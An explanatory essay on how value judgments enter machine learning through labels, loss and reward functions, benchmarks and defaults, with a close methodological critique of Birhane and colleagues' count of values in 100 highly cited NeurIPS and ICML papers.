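# Value judgments embedded in machine learning research and engineering defaults

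## What counts as a value judgment in a machine learning system

In machine learning, engineers supply examples or feedback, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it does well on them, so nobody has to write out every rule the program should follow. Someone has to define "does well" by picking the examples, the quantity to predict, the formula that scores mistakes, and the test that ranks one system above another. Some of these choices are purely engineering. Others also settle what the system is for, or how much harm to accept for how much benefit, and an engineer can make such a choice without noticing. Even a choice that looks technical therefore raises the questions of what end it serves and who decided on that end.

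A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A firm wants a small robot to deliver parcels along city pavements. The robot needs a camera system that recognises people and a controller that decides where to drive.

### Values, ends and means

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, uses "value" in a sense common in the philosophy of science, to mean a property that people regard as desirable in a thing of a given kind. Accuracy, for example, is a value in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The same property can be desirable in one kind of thing and undesirable in another. Speed is a value in an antelope, but in a delivery robot it is a value only up to the point where pedestrians have to get out of the way.

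In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf separate four uses of the word "value": criteria for choosing, causes that influence scientists' decisions, beliefs about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. The definition of a value as a property that is desirable in a given kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope, is closest to the first. On that reading, a value judgment is a judgment that some property or outcome is desirable, or that it is worth more than another.

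An end is what a system or project is for, and a means is whatever helps achieve it. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn this into a procedure. Designers list a task's objectives, ask why each one is important, and keep asking why of each answer until they reach objectives they count as fundamental. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time, while avoiding tolls is a way to save money. Designers could also ask why time matters, so deciding where to stop is itself a value judgment.

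Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, examine why medical imaging researchers might adapt a foundation model (a large model already trained by others for many uses) or train their own from scratch. Their method is mostly theoretical. They propose reasons a person might have for each option and trace how those reasons connect. For example, a researcher may want a fast algorithm that needs little memory simply because such algorithms seem better, or because it uses less energy, in which case speed is a means of protecting the environment. Concern for the environment could support either option, because reusing a foundation model saves energy in training, but its size means it uses more energy every time someone runs it. A researcher who wants speed and one who wants novelty may also both train their own models, for unrelated reasons. It is therefore risky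 to infer a researcher's goal from a technical choice without further evidence.

### Values about knowledge and values about people

Philosophers call properties that help people find the truth "epistemic values". *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with machine learning tests, lists the five that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Non-epistemic values are ethical, social or political, such as welfare and fairness.

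What counts as a value judgment has no sharp boundary, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also acknowledges. One reason is that even a value about knowledge comes without a unit of measurement, as Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Efficient use of computing resources, for example, could mean less running time, fewer arithmetic operations or fewer passes through the data. Operationalizing a value means turning it into something that people can measure, and there is usually more than one way to do it.

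Measuring predictive power also involves value judgments. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive reports that are correct, such as how often a person is there when the robot's camera reports one. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, such as how many of the people in front of the robot the camera reports. A designer who wants an accurate camera has to decide how much each of these counts, and a sensible answer depends on what happens to a person the camera misses. Defining accuracy therefore requires a judgment about welfare. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, whose seriousness depends on the consequences of the mistake. Whether researchers can or should keep such considerations out of their work is an old dispute.

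### How a system comes together

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine each stage of a system's development for decisions in which the people affected have a stake. The first decision, made before any code is written, is whether to build the system at all. A firm with parcels to deliver, for example, could hire a cyclist instead.

If the firm builds the robot, it must define the camera's task and its labels. A label is the recorded answer for one example, here "person" or "no person" for each photograph, and the model learns to reproduce it. The firm must decide whether a child in a pushchair counts as a person, and whether a figure on a poster does. Labellers will sometimes disagree, so the firm also needs a rule for settling disagreements. In other tasks, nobody can record what the designers want, so they use a proxy label,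 a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, a firm that wants to predict whether customers are content may have to train its model to predict whether they complain.

Engineers next gather photographs, use most of them for training and hold some back for testing. A camera system trained on photographs from one city in summer daylight tends to work best in summer daylight. Bachmann and colleagues observe that training data often comes from many sources, while a small group of people decides how to collect and select it. The engineers also pick an architecture, the general form of the model, which affects how much energy the model uses and how easily people can explain its output.

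A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to make that score small. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so a camera system gets the same penalty for missing a pedestrian as for stopping for a shadow. If the engineers set the penalty for missing a pedestrian to 10 instead, the trained system will generally behave differently.

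The controller needs another method, because nobody has a list of correct steering movements for it to copy. In reinforcement learning a program, which engineers call the agent, acts and receives numerical feedback on what follows. The reward function is the formula that produces this feedback at each step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the arithmetic. Leaving aside any extra discount on later rewards, the rewards from one complete run add up to a total, the return:

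*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

Training then looks for the policy, a rule that links situations to actions, with the highest average return. The designer has to identify every outcome that matters, express each as a quantity and combine them into a single number. Anything the designer forgets has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, write that leaving an outcome out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

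Finally the engineers compare their system with others, often on a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark for prediction down into a problem, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric and a public leaderboard. A famous early one, MNIST, asks for the digit in a small image of handwriting; current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider it solved. The score is an average. For *n* test examples with inputs *x* and labels *y*, a model *f* and a metric *ℓ* that measures the error on one example, it is

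(1/*n*) × [*ℓ*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

If one test photograph in a thousand shows a wheelchair user and the camera misses every one, its accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the metric can use a different formula from the training loss, so a single project can contain two different judgments about which errors matter.

Each of these stages has settings that nobody on the team picks. A default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it, and many defaults come from a software library (a package of ready-made code) or an earlier paper. Bachmann and colleagues complain that a small number of people make the consequential decisions in AI development. When a project uses a default, the person who chose that setting may never have heard of the project.

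### Three ways a value can be present

In the plainest case, an author states a value, for example by presenting it as a merit that a new method is faster or more accurate than the previous one. Birhane and colleagues counted statements of this kind and described them as "uplifting" the value.

An author can also rely on a value without stating it. Suppose a paper on the robot's camera reports higher average accuracy and concludes that the new camera is safer to put on the street. The conclusion follows only if the remaining errors are no worse than the ones that went away, an assumption the paper never mentions. To find such a value, a reader has to infer the missing premise, and another reader may infer a different one. This evidence is weaker than a quotation, but it is sometimes the best available.

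A formula can imply a value that nobody held. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four things people can mean when they call a scientific choice value-laden: non-epistemic values may justify the choice, such values may motivate the person who makes it, someone's values may causally influence it, or it may help or harm something of value in the world. Only motivation requires the value to be among the chooser's own reasons, and even then she may not be conscious of it. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms, began to encourage researchers to collect data on sex and break down their results by it. Ward argues that a concern for equality shapes the choices of a scientist who follows this guidance, even if she has no such concern and does not know where the guidance came from.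 Values can likewise shape an engineer's choices through an inherited default, even if she does not hold those values or know where the default came from.

Elliott and Korf go a little further and allow that an institution can establish criteria even if no individual scientist believes that what those criteria promote is desirable. A number in a reward function may be chosen with even less deliberation. An engineer might enter a round number and keep it because the robot learns to drive tolerably well. Knox and colleagues suspect that this sort of trial and error is widespread in reward design. Such a number still works as a criterion because it fixes an implied trade-off, the rate at which the formula gives up one outcome for another. Someone who reserves the word "value" for beliefs could fairly say that the formula contains a number with effects but no value.

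### Testing for an implied trade-off

The test is to find two outcomes that the formula scores equally and ask whether anyone would accept the exchange.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 5 for each collision. A day with 105 parcels and one collision then scores the same as a day with 100 parcels and none, so one collision offsets five deliveries. Whether the firm or a pedestrian would accept that trade surely depends on how serious the collision is, but the robot loses 5 points whether it scrapes a hedge or breaks someone's leg.

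Designers rarely face a certain collision; they face a risk of one. Knox and colleagues therefore apply the test to gambles. They take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C, and look for the probability *p* of the good outcome at which the gamble and the safe option have the same score:

*G*(B) = *p* × *G*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(A)

Suppose a delivery robot scores 0 points for staying in the depot, 1 for a successful delivery and −5 for a trip that ends in a collision with the parcel undelivered. If *p* is the probability of a successful delivery, the indifference point is where 0 = *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 5/6. Sending the robot out therefore scores better on average than keeping it in if fewer than one trip in six ends in a collision.

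A designer can now compare that rate with one that people would tolerate. If the city would accept one collision in 10,000 trips, the same equation gives a penalty of 9,999, about two thousand times the figure in the formula. This gap is not obvious from the number −5 alone. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so 2 points per parcel and −10 per collision would rank every outcome in the same order.

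The engineer could reasonably reply that the penalty of 5 may have been there only to get training started, because with a penalty of 9,999, a robot that cannot yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest starting from a more capable policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The need for a low penalty early in training does not justify the trade if the penalty is still that low when training ends.

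The test is also limited because it examines the formula, not the robot. Training is imperfect, so the robot may collide more or less often than would be optimal under the formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from the proxy that the agent actually optimizes. The test can reveal a gap between the true reward function and the proxy.

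Designers can also reverse the procedure. Shi and Knox derive the weights from people's answers to "would you rather" questions about hypothetical outcomes. For example, a designer might ask the firm's safety manager whether she would rather have 100 parcels and one collision, or 50 parcels and none. If she picks the second, the penalty for a collision must exceed the value of 50 parcels, and the next question can narrow the range further. The resulting formula contains a trade-off that she chose, and a pedestrian who shares the pavement with the robot might have answered differently.

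## How the values in 100 highly cited papers were counted

For a study published in 2022, Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential machine learning papers sentence by sentence and recorded every property that a sentence presented as desirable. By their count, 96% of the papers present performance as desirable and none mentions justice. Both figures depend on which papers they chose, what they counted as a statement of value, and which values they grouped together.

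### Choosing the papers

The papers come from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), which the team considered the most prestigious of the field's long-running conferences. Acceptance there helps a researcher's career, and authors write to persuade reviewers from the same community. Their papers therefore show what they expect that community to value, which may differ from what they value themselves. A researcher who worries about surveillance but expects reviewers to find the subject irrelevant would probably leave it out, and the count would miss that concern.

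Birhane and colleagues took the most cited papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The last two years were the most recent available when they began, and they included the earlier two to avoid mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting value. Citation counts came from Semantic Scholar, a public database of scientific papers that they acknowledge contains errors. The sample includes one paper that never appeared at NeurIPS because it was retracted before publication. They also report one stray paper from 2010, though their own list has two. The list contains 47 papers from the earlier period and 53 from the later one. These slips hardly affect a figure like 96%, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between the two periods.

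Annotators read only the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, which came to over 3,500 sentences, or about 35 per paper. Authors usually make the case for their work in those parts, so the choice suits a study of what they present as desirable. However, the count would miss a warning about misuse in an experiments section.

### Turning sentences into categories

The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, including the Menlo Report (a US Department of Homeland Security document on the ethics of computing research) and Floridi and Cowls's five principles for AI. Because these values were on the list from the beginning, annotators looked for them in every paper, so their absence from the results is informative.

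The annotators then picked ten papers at random and read them together. They marked the seven values, added new ones, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. After this pilot they went through the full set, comparing each sentence with the list and with earlier annotations. Any annotator could nominate a new value, and the group decided whether to add it. They also re-annotated papers from early in the process. By the end they were checking each sentence for 75 values.

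A sentence can carry several labels. Birhane and colleagues print 100 randomly chosen examples in an appendix. One, from a paper comparing training methods, recommends a method that uses fewer resources than standard approaches and performs about as well. Its labels are "large scale", "performance" and "requires few resources". The examples also show how broadly the annotators understood "uplifting". They applied "generalization" to an admission that a paper does not address errors on test data, and "flexibility/extensibility" to a complaint that earlier researchers could apply their method only to linear networks. Both labels are reasonable, since a writer who points out a gap usually implies that filling it would be good.

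Some of the other labels are harder to defend. In research ethics, "beneficence" roughly means doing good to people. Two of the random examples have that label, but both are about technical advantages. One describes the "beneficial effect" of a training strategy on test results, and the other introduces the "benefits" of using a certain kind of equation solver. A sentence labeled "simplicity" explains that the lower layers of a network detect simple features. The annotators had access to the whole paper, so a label that looks odd beside a single sentence may have had a good reason. Even so, some sentences counted as uplifting a value do little more than mention it.

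Finally, the team combined labels that authors used as synonyms or that were closely related. "Performance" included accuracy and state-of-the-art results. "Building on past work" combined classic and recent work, and "generalization" included flexibility and avoiding a discrepancy between training and test data. "Efficiency", the broadest category, combined eight labels: efficiency in general, efficient use of data, energy, labels and memory, speed, low cost, and reduced training time. "Requires few resources" stayed separate, although it is surely closely related to low cost.

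These merges combine 16 labels into four, which would reduce the original 75 to 63, but the paper reports 59. The 59 are values that the analyzed papers uplift, so labels that annotators looked for but never found, such as justice, may explain some of the difference.

Merging labels can raise the percentages, which are shares of papers. A paper belongs to a merged category if it has any of that category's labels, so the category is at least as common as its most common label. If 60 of the 100 papers uplifted accuracy and 60 uplifted state-of-the-art results, a category merging the two could contain anywhere from 60 to 100 papers. Four of the six most common values in the study are merged categories.

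### What the papers uplift

Birhane and colleagues found these values most often:

- performance, in 96% of papers
- generalization (doing well on new data or tasks), in 89%
- building on past work, in 88%
- quantitative evidence, in 85%
- efficiency, in 84%
- novelty, in 77%

A paper counts toward a value's percentage if even one sentence mentions it, so a high percentage does not mean that papers dwell on the value. If each of a paper's 35 sentences independently had a 5% chance of mentioning efficiency, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%. An average of fewer than two sentences per paper could therefore produce a figure close to the one the team found for efficiency. The counts show that authors very widely treat these properties as worth mentioning, but not how strongly they value them or which they would give up first.

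None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and mentions of other ethical principles and user rights were very rare. The sample does include a 2008 paper on a privacy-preserving version of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for classification. That paper arguably serves people's autonomy, whether or not it uses the word. The zero counts reflect only what authors wrote, so people may still have benefited from the methods.

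The team also scored how each paper connects its project to a need in society. They traced what they call the justificatory chain, the series of reasons that leads from a broad goal to the project.

| Link to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| States a need but does not justify the link | 17% |
| States a need and somewhat justifies the link | 11% |
| States a need and rigorously justifies the link | 4% |

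Most papers appealed instead to the needs of other researchers, such as understanding why a training method works, handling larger datasets or having a new benchmark. Papers that mentioned real-world applications mostly did so in the introduction and seldom returned to them. The annotators gave the top score, "rigorous", to any discussion as detailed as the usual discussion of a project's technical implications, whether or not they found it convincing. The top scores went to papers on language models that handle several languages, on defences against machine-written fake news, and on topic models, which sort documents by subject.

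A similar scale covered possible harm.

| Discussion of negative potential | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention any | 98% |
| Mentions it but does not discuss it | 1% |
| Discusses it | 1% |
| Deepens understanding of it | 0% |

Only one of the 100 papers discusses negative potential, and its subject is fake news, which is itself a harm. Another, which introduces SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language systems, only mentions it. Birhane and colleagues found it especially striking that papers on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images didn't mention negative potential, even though other researchers had already studied the misuse of these technologies. These omissions are stronger evidence than the overall 98%, because a system for generating realistic video has fairly obvious bad uses, while nobody expects a proof about how fast an algorithm converges to discuss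 harms.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators worked on each of 40 papers to measure consistency. The pairs agreed 87.0% of the time when assigning values, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Most of the 75 labels do not apply to most papers, so two people can agree often just by leaving out the same labels. If each applied one label in ten at random, they would agree 82% of the time, with both leaving out a given label 81% of the time and both applying it 1% of the time.

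Kappa statistics correct for this. In their basic form,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the agreement that annotators reached and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means that they did no better than chance, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. For the values in each paper, Birhane and colleagues obtained 0.45, using a "fuzzy" variant that allows several labels per item, and they call this moderate agreement. As a rough guide, putting 0.87 and 0.45 into the basic formula gives a chance agreement of about 0.76. On that reading the annotators covered a little less than half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

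A kappa of 0.45 is too low for the labels to establish whether a particular paper uplifts a particular value. That requires reading the paper. Totals across 100 papers can be steadier, because one annotator's extra labels may offset another's omissions. But kappa does not detect mistakes that both annotators make, such as treating any "benefit" as beneficence. It also combines all the labels into one figure, although agreement was probably better on performance, which has an obvious vocabulary, than on values expressed less directly.

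Agreement on the two scales was higher, at 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative potential. These are weighted kappas, which treat a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between distant categories. Raters could therefore have disagreed often about whether a link was "somewhat" or "rigorously" justified and still scored 0.60, so the difference between 11% and 4% does not support strong conclusions. The published scores also differ slightly between the abstract and the appendix. The appendix lists 71, 16, 9 and 3 papers in the four categories, plus one paper with a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. By that count, 12% of papers justify a link to a societal need at least somewhat, compared with 15% in the abstract. In both counts, most papers mention no such need.

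The 0.79 for negative potential comes from the 40 papers that two people annotated. At most two of these scored above the lowest category, since only two papers in the whole sample did. The figure is therefore mainly evidence that annotators could recognise a paper with no discussion of harm, which is easy.

The team used Kendall's W to measure how closely the annotators' rankings of values, from most to least common, matched. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and the annotators reached 0.80. If all six contributed a ranking, the average correlation between any two rankings was 0.76. This is good evidence that some values are common and others rare. It is much weaker evidence for the order of neighbouring values, because annotators can get a high W by agreeing about the two ends of a long list. Generalization at 89% and building on past work at 88%, for example,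 are effectively tied.

Birhane and colleagues also report perfect consensus on the list of values and on the five that dominate. They reached this consensus through discussion, so it is not an independent test of the procedure. All the annotators are authors on the paper, which openly sets out to challenge the idea that machine learning is neutral, and they acknowledge that other researchers might make somewhat different choices. They expect that a team following a similar approach would find much the same top values. That is easy to believe for performance, but an outside team annotating the same papers would test the finer distinctions much better than more agreement within this team.

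### What changed between the two versions

The team's revisions give some idea of how much the counts can change. Birhane and colleagues released an earlier version in 2021, also based on 100 highly cited papers from the two conferences. It listed 67 values, while the 2022 version listed 59. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in the 2021 version, appearing in 87% of papers. In the 2022 version, the figure was 96%.

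The nine-point rise must come from how the team annotated and grouped the papers, since the papers themselves did not change. The most likely cause is the broad performance category. A paper that claims high accuracy but never uses a more general word for performance counts under the merged category and might not count under a narrower one. Second readings of some papers could also have added labels.

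Performance ranks first in both versions, but the order of the values below it is less certain. In the 2022 version, generalization, building on past work, quantitative evidence and efficiency are within five percentage points of each other, which is less than performance's percentage changed between versions. A slightly different set of merges could easily reorder them. Anyone quoting the study should give the version along with the percentage, and should probably describe these four values as very common without ranking them.

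### Papers outside the sample

Birhane and colleagues used purposive sampling, which means choosing documents because they are likely to be informative. They wanted to examine influential papers in depth. A random sample would support an estimate for machine learning papers in general, but it would also include many papers that few people read. The team limits its claims to the papers in this set and leaves it to later work to test whether the pattern holds in other years and at other conferences. Typical papers could well differ. For example, a paper that applies a known method to crop disease may discuss society more and attract fewer citations than one that introduces a general-purpose algorithm.

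In an appendix, Birhane and colleagues describe one attempt to extend the analysis. They used their annotated sentences to train a simple classifier for each value with at least 20 examples. Each classifier was based only on which words a sentence contained. They tested the classifiers on 300 held-back sentences and measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Most classifiers scored about 0.5 or less, and the one for "unifying ideas" scored 0. Only a few scored above 0.75, including those for performance, accuracy and state-of-the-art results, which authors tend to express in a small set of words.

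Birhane and colleagues then ran the classifiers on every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020. The values came out in broadly the same order of frequency as in the 100 papers, though many appeared more often, as one would expect from a search of the full text. The team also extended the NeurIPS search for performance values back to 1987, and the results suggest that these values gradually became more common. They warn against relying on any of these findings because most of the classifiers worked poorly. The performance result is the most believable because those classifiers were among the good ones, but even they were applied to papers from decades outside their training data. Later researchers have automated the task on a larger scale, for example in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025).

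The dates of the sample matter most for the figures on harm. The newest papers are from 2019, before NeurIPS began to require authors to write about the broader impacts of their work, so the 98% describes what authors did before this was required. Later papers may discuss harm more simply because the rules changed, and a count of them would have to separate what authors volunteer from what they write to satisfy a requirement.

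### Company ties

The study also recorded where the authors worked and who funded them. Birhane and colleagues report four measures of company involvement, which are easy to mix up.

| Measure | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| Papers with an author from a big-tech company | 13% | 47% |
| Papers with any company tie, through authors or funding | 45% | 79% |
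| Papers with any big-tech tie, through authors or funding | 21% | 66% |

The paper's introduction puts the rise from 24% to 55% right next to the rise from 21% to 66%. The second pair is big tech's share of all the papers, not just of the company-affiliated ones as a reader might assume, and it includes funding. Counting authors alone, big tech's share rose from 13% to 47%, or from about 6 papers to about 25. In samples this small, each paper moves a percentage by roughly two points, but the increases are far too large to be explained by a few misclassified papers.

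"Big tech" here means a fixed list of 15 companies, which the team took from earlier work, adding DeepMind. It includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI, which did not exist in 2008. A list drawn up with hindsight tends to show growth because it contains the companies that later became important. The figures for companies of any kind do not have this problem, and they also rose steeply.

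The share of papers with university ties fell to 81% in the later period, slightly above the 79% with company ties. The two groups overlap because one paper can have authors from both. Of the papers with university ties, 80% had ties to an elite university, which the team defined as one of the top 50 in an international computer science ranking.

The sample probably overstates company involvement in the field as a whole. Birhane and colleagues compare their results with Ahmed and Wahed's automated count of papers from 57 computer science conferences, which included papers regardless of citations. In that count, 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers had a company author in 2019, up from 10% at both in 2005. Among the most cited papers of 2018 and 2019, the share was 55%. Other researchers may find companies' work more useful, or companies' papers may get more attention for other reasons.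 The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

Birhane and colleagues regard the growth in company ties as consistent with their broader argument that the field's leading values concentrate power. This is weak evidence, because company ties and an interest in efficiency could both have grown along with the cost of computing. Comparing the values in papers with and without company ties would be a more direct check, and the team has published the annotations needed to do it.

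## What performance, generalization and efficiency mean in those papers

Nearly every paper in the sample presents performance as desirable, but the word means little until the authors decide what to measure. Birhane and colleagues therefore examined how the papers put the most common values into practice. They found that authors usually choose one of several possible meanings, seldom explain why, and tend to favour meanings that suit large, well-funded organisations. The text of the papers alone is not enough evidence for the claim about large organisations.

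### Performance

In these papers, good performance usually means a better score than earlier methods on some dataset. A typical claim is that a new method "greatly outperforms the current state of the art". The score is usually an average. Birhane and colleagues found that authors consistently weight every prediction equally and never discuss doing otherwise, although fairness researchers have proposed alternatives. With equal weights, the delivery robot's camera could miss every wheelchair user and still score well.

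This way of measuring performance also assumes the labels are correct. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* cites research that found errors in an average of 3.3% of the labels in some widely used datasets, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. Some questions, such as the gender of a stranger in a photograph, may have no single correct answer.

Dataset size also matters, because some kinds of model do best with a little data and others with a lot. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) discusses ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images. In its 2012 competition, a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. One team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning in the preceding 16 months, but those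 wins had far less impact than the ImageNet result, which people often cite to explain the rise of deep learning.

In 2010 the ImageNet competition had about 1.46 million images, while its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000. Dotan and Milli argue that researchers began to judge methods by how they perform when data and computing power are plentiful, the conditions that suit deep learning best. Researchers might have ranked the methods differently if they had asked which one learns most from 20,000 images.

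Authors also use "progress", "improvement" and "success" to mean higher accuracy. Progress could instead mean that a system has become safer, or that the people it affects have more say in how it works. A robot that injures fewer pedestrians than last year's model would be an improvement in that sense, even if its camera system were only as accurate.

### Generalization

Researchers usually show that a model generalizes by testing it on more datasets, as in "We demonstrate our algorithm on multiple datasets and show that it outperforms relevant baselines." (A baseline is an existing method used for comparison.) Generalization then means only performance on more datasets. Birhane and colleagues found that researchers rarely justify their choice of datasets or give reasons to expect similar results elsewhere. An image recognition system that does well on five sets of photographs from large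 cities may still fail in a village without pavements.

Anyone who expects a model to generalize also assumes that new data will resemble old data, or that people should treat it as if it did. Nobody could learn anything from data without some assumption of this kind, but it becomes a value judgment when the old data records decisions that people would now reject. Suppose a firm trains a model on its past hiring. The model might generalize very well, in that it correctly predicts whom the firm's managers would have hired, and therefore repeat their prejudices. Its predictions would also affect later data, because applicants it rejects would never get a chance to prove it wrong. According to Birhane and colleagues, none of the 100 papers tries to counteract this problem or acknowledges it.

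Some of the papers do examine the technical side of the assumption, which is whether the future will resemble the past, rather than whether it should. One sentence in the appendix by Birhane and colleagues gives a limitation of a paper's results, which mostly require new data to be a mixture of the sources the model learned from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht and colleagues, is also in the sample.

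Researchers could instead value how well a system fits one setting. A tool that a rural clinic designs with its patients might do badly on data from elsewhere and still meet the clinic's needs.

### Efficiency

An efficient method gets the same result with less of some resource, so people who adopt it can either save that resource or use it to do more work. Birhane and colleagues found that authors mostly intend the second use. For example, Espeholt and colleagues say that IMPALA, their system for training reinforcement learning agents, uses a single machine more efficiently and "also scales to thousands of machines". Many papers present evidence that efficiency helps people scale up. By the team's reading, none presents evidence that it helps communities with few resources, or that it reduces carbon emissions or the amount of hardware and data people use. An alternative measure of efficiency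 would be how many people could run a method on equipment they already own.

Not all the examples fit this pattern. Tan and Le report that their image classifier, EfficientNet, beat the best existing accuracy "using 8.4x fewer parameters" and ran 6.1 times faster. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them generally needs less memory. These reductions help anyone who runs the model, even though the paper's subtitle is about scaling models up.

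The team also reports that 84% of the papers value efficiency, but only 15% of those (about 13 papers) value requiring few resources. Part of this gap comes from how the team merged its labels, since a paper that praises a method for using little energy and memory could count toward the 84% but not the 15%. Some complaints about waste received neither kind of label. One of the random examples, labelled only "accuracy", criticises a procedure that trains each candidate network fully, "only to measure its accuracy whilst throwing away all the trained weights".

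The passages are better evidence for the scaling claim than the percentages are. Since the annotations are public, someone could check the claim directly by sorting every sentence about efficiency by whether the promised benefit is saving resources, scaling up, or both.

### Novelty

When authors call their work new, they usually mean that it contains a new method or theorem. One example reads: "To our knowledge, this is the first attack algorithm proposed for this threat model." Birhane and colleagues found very few papers that present applying an existing method in a new area, making a philosophical argument or synthesizing earlier work as a merit. A different standard of novelty might give more credit to the first hospital to use a 20-year-old algorithm to shorten its waiting lists.

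The team adds that authors point out the limits of earlier work to promote their own, but rarely criticise its datasets, methods or goals. This is a little too strong about methods. The sample includes Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which is about breaking other researchers' defences against deliberately misleading inputs. Another random example reports that several recent ways of evaluating topic models are inaccurate. Both criticisms are technical, so it could still be true that authors seldom question what the methods are for.

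Birhane and colleagues also write that the field does not count work that criticises or repairs harmful datasets as novel. Their sample cannot show this because it contains only accepted, heavily cited papers. Rejected submissions and their reviews would be much better evidence.

### From these meanings to the centralization of power

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that centralize power, by which they mean that the definitions disproportionately benefit people who are already powerful and neglect those who are worst off. The reasons appear in different parts of their paper. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

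1. Authors measure performance on large existing datasets, and well-funded groups can obtain and process such datasets most easily.
2. Authors prize models that work across many tasks, and whoever controls such a model gains influence in many areas at once.
3. Authors prize efficiency mostly because it allows larger models, and the richest groups can take this furthest.
4. Authors look for novelty in methods and seldom criticise datasets or goals, and so these standards persist.
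5. The field's values, as authors currently define them, therefore help to concentrate power.

Each premise combines a claim about what authors write with a claim about its effects. A careful reading of 100 papers can support the first kind of claim, including claims about what authors leave out. To find out who gains, researchers would have to learn who adopted these methods, what they did with them, and how they fared against competitors with less money.

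So far, the claims about who gains rest largely on argument. Dotan and Milli, one of whom also co-wrote the values study, compare computing power with golden rice, which is genetically modified to contain vitamin A. They draw on the philosopher Kevin Elliott, who contrasts golden rice with encouraging people to eat local crops that already contain the vitamin. Even if golden rice is cheap, it makes people rely on the companies that sell the rice and probably the pesticides and fertilisers for it. Deep learning relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once. Their price keeps poorer groups out, but Dotan and Milli argue that even cheap GPUs would leave researchers dependent on the corporations that make them.

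The comparison works only where another method can do the job without GPUs. Such a method often exists for predicting missed appointments from a clinic's records. For translating between dozens of languages, there is probably no equally good alternative, and refusing to use GPUs would likely mean worse translations.

*Should attention be all we need?* (2022) makes a related argument about generalization. If one model can handle language, images and reasoning, whoever controls it has power over more areas of life. Its mistakes also spread further. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects can lose ten opportunities instead of one. Making the model free for anyone to use would remove the developer's exclusive control, but its mistakes would still spread.

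### Useful for almost any end

Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the centralization argument, but it faces some serious objections. One is that performance and efficiency are useful for almost any purpose. A charity that maps flood damage and an advertising company both want accurate, fast models. On this view, wanting an accurate classifier is not in itself political.

A defender of the argument can reply that the papers define these terms more narrowly than people ordinarily use them. The charity wants accuracy on flooded villages, perhaps after training on a few hundred photographs, and it gains little from a method that does better only when trained on millions. A method can also be useful to everyone and still be far more useful to some. The objection therefore refutes the idea that anyone who values performance favours concentrated power, but not the more specific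 complaint about measuring performance only where data and computing are abundant.

### What silence shows

Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because limited space forces authors to decide what to emphasise. Authors may therefore leave out things they care about, so an omission is weak evidence of indifference and almost no evidence of the effects their methods later had.

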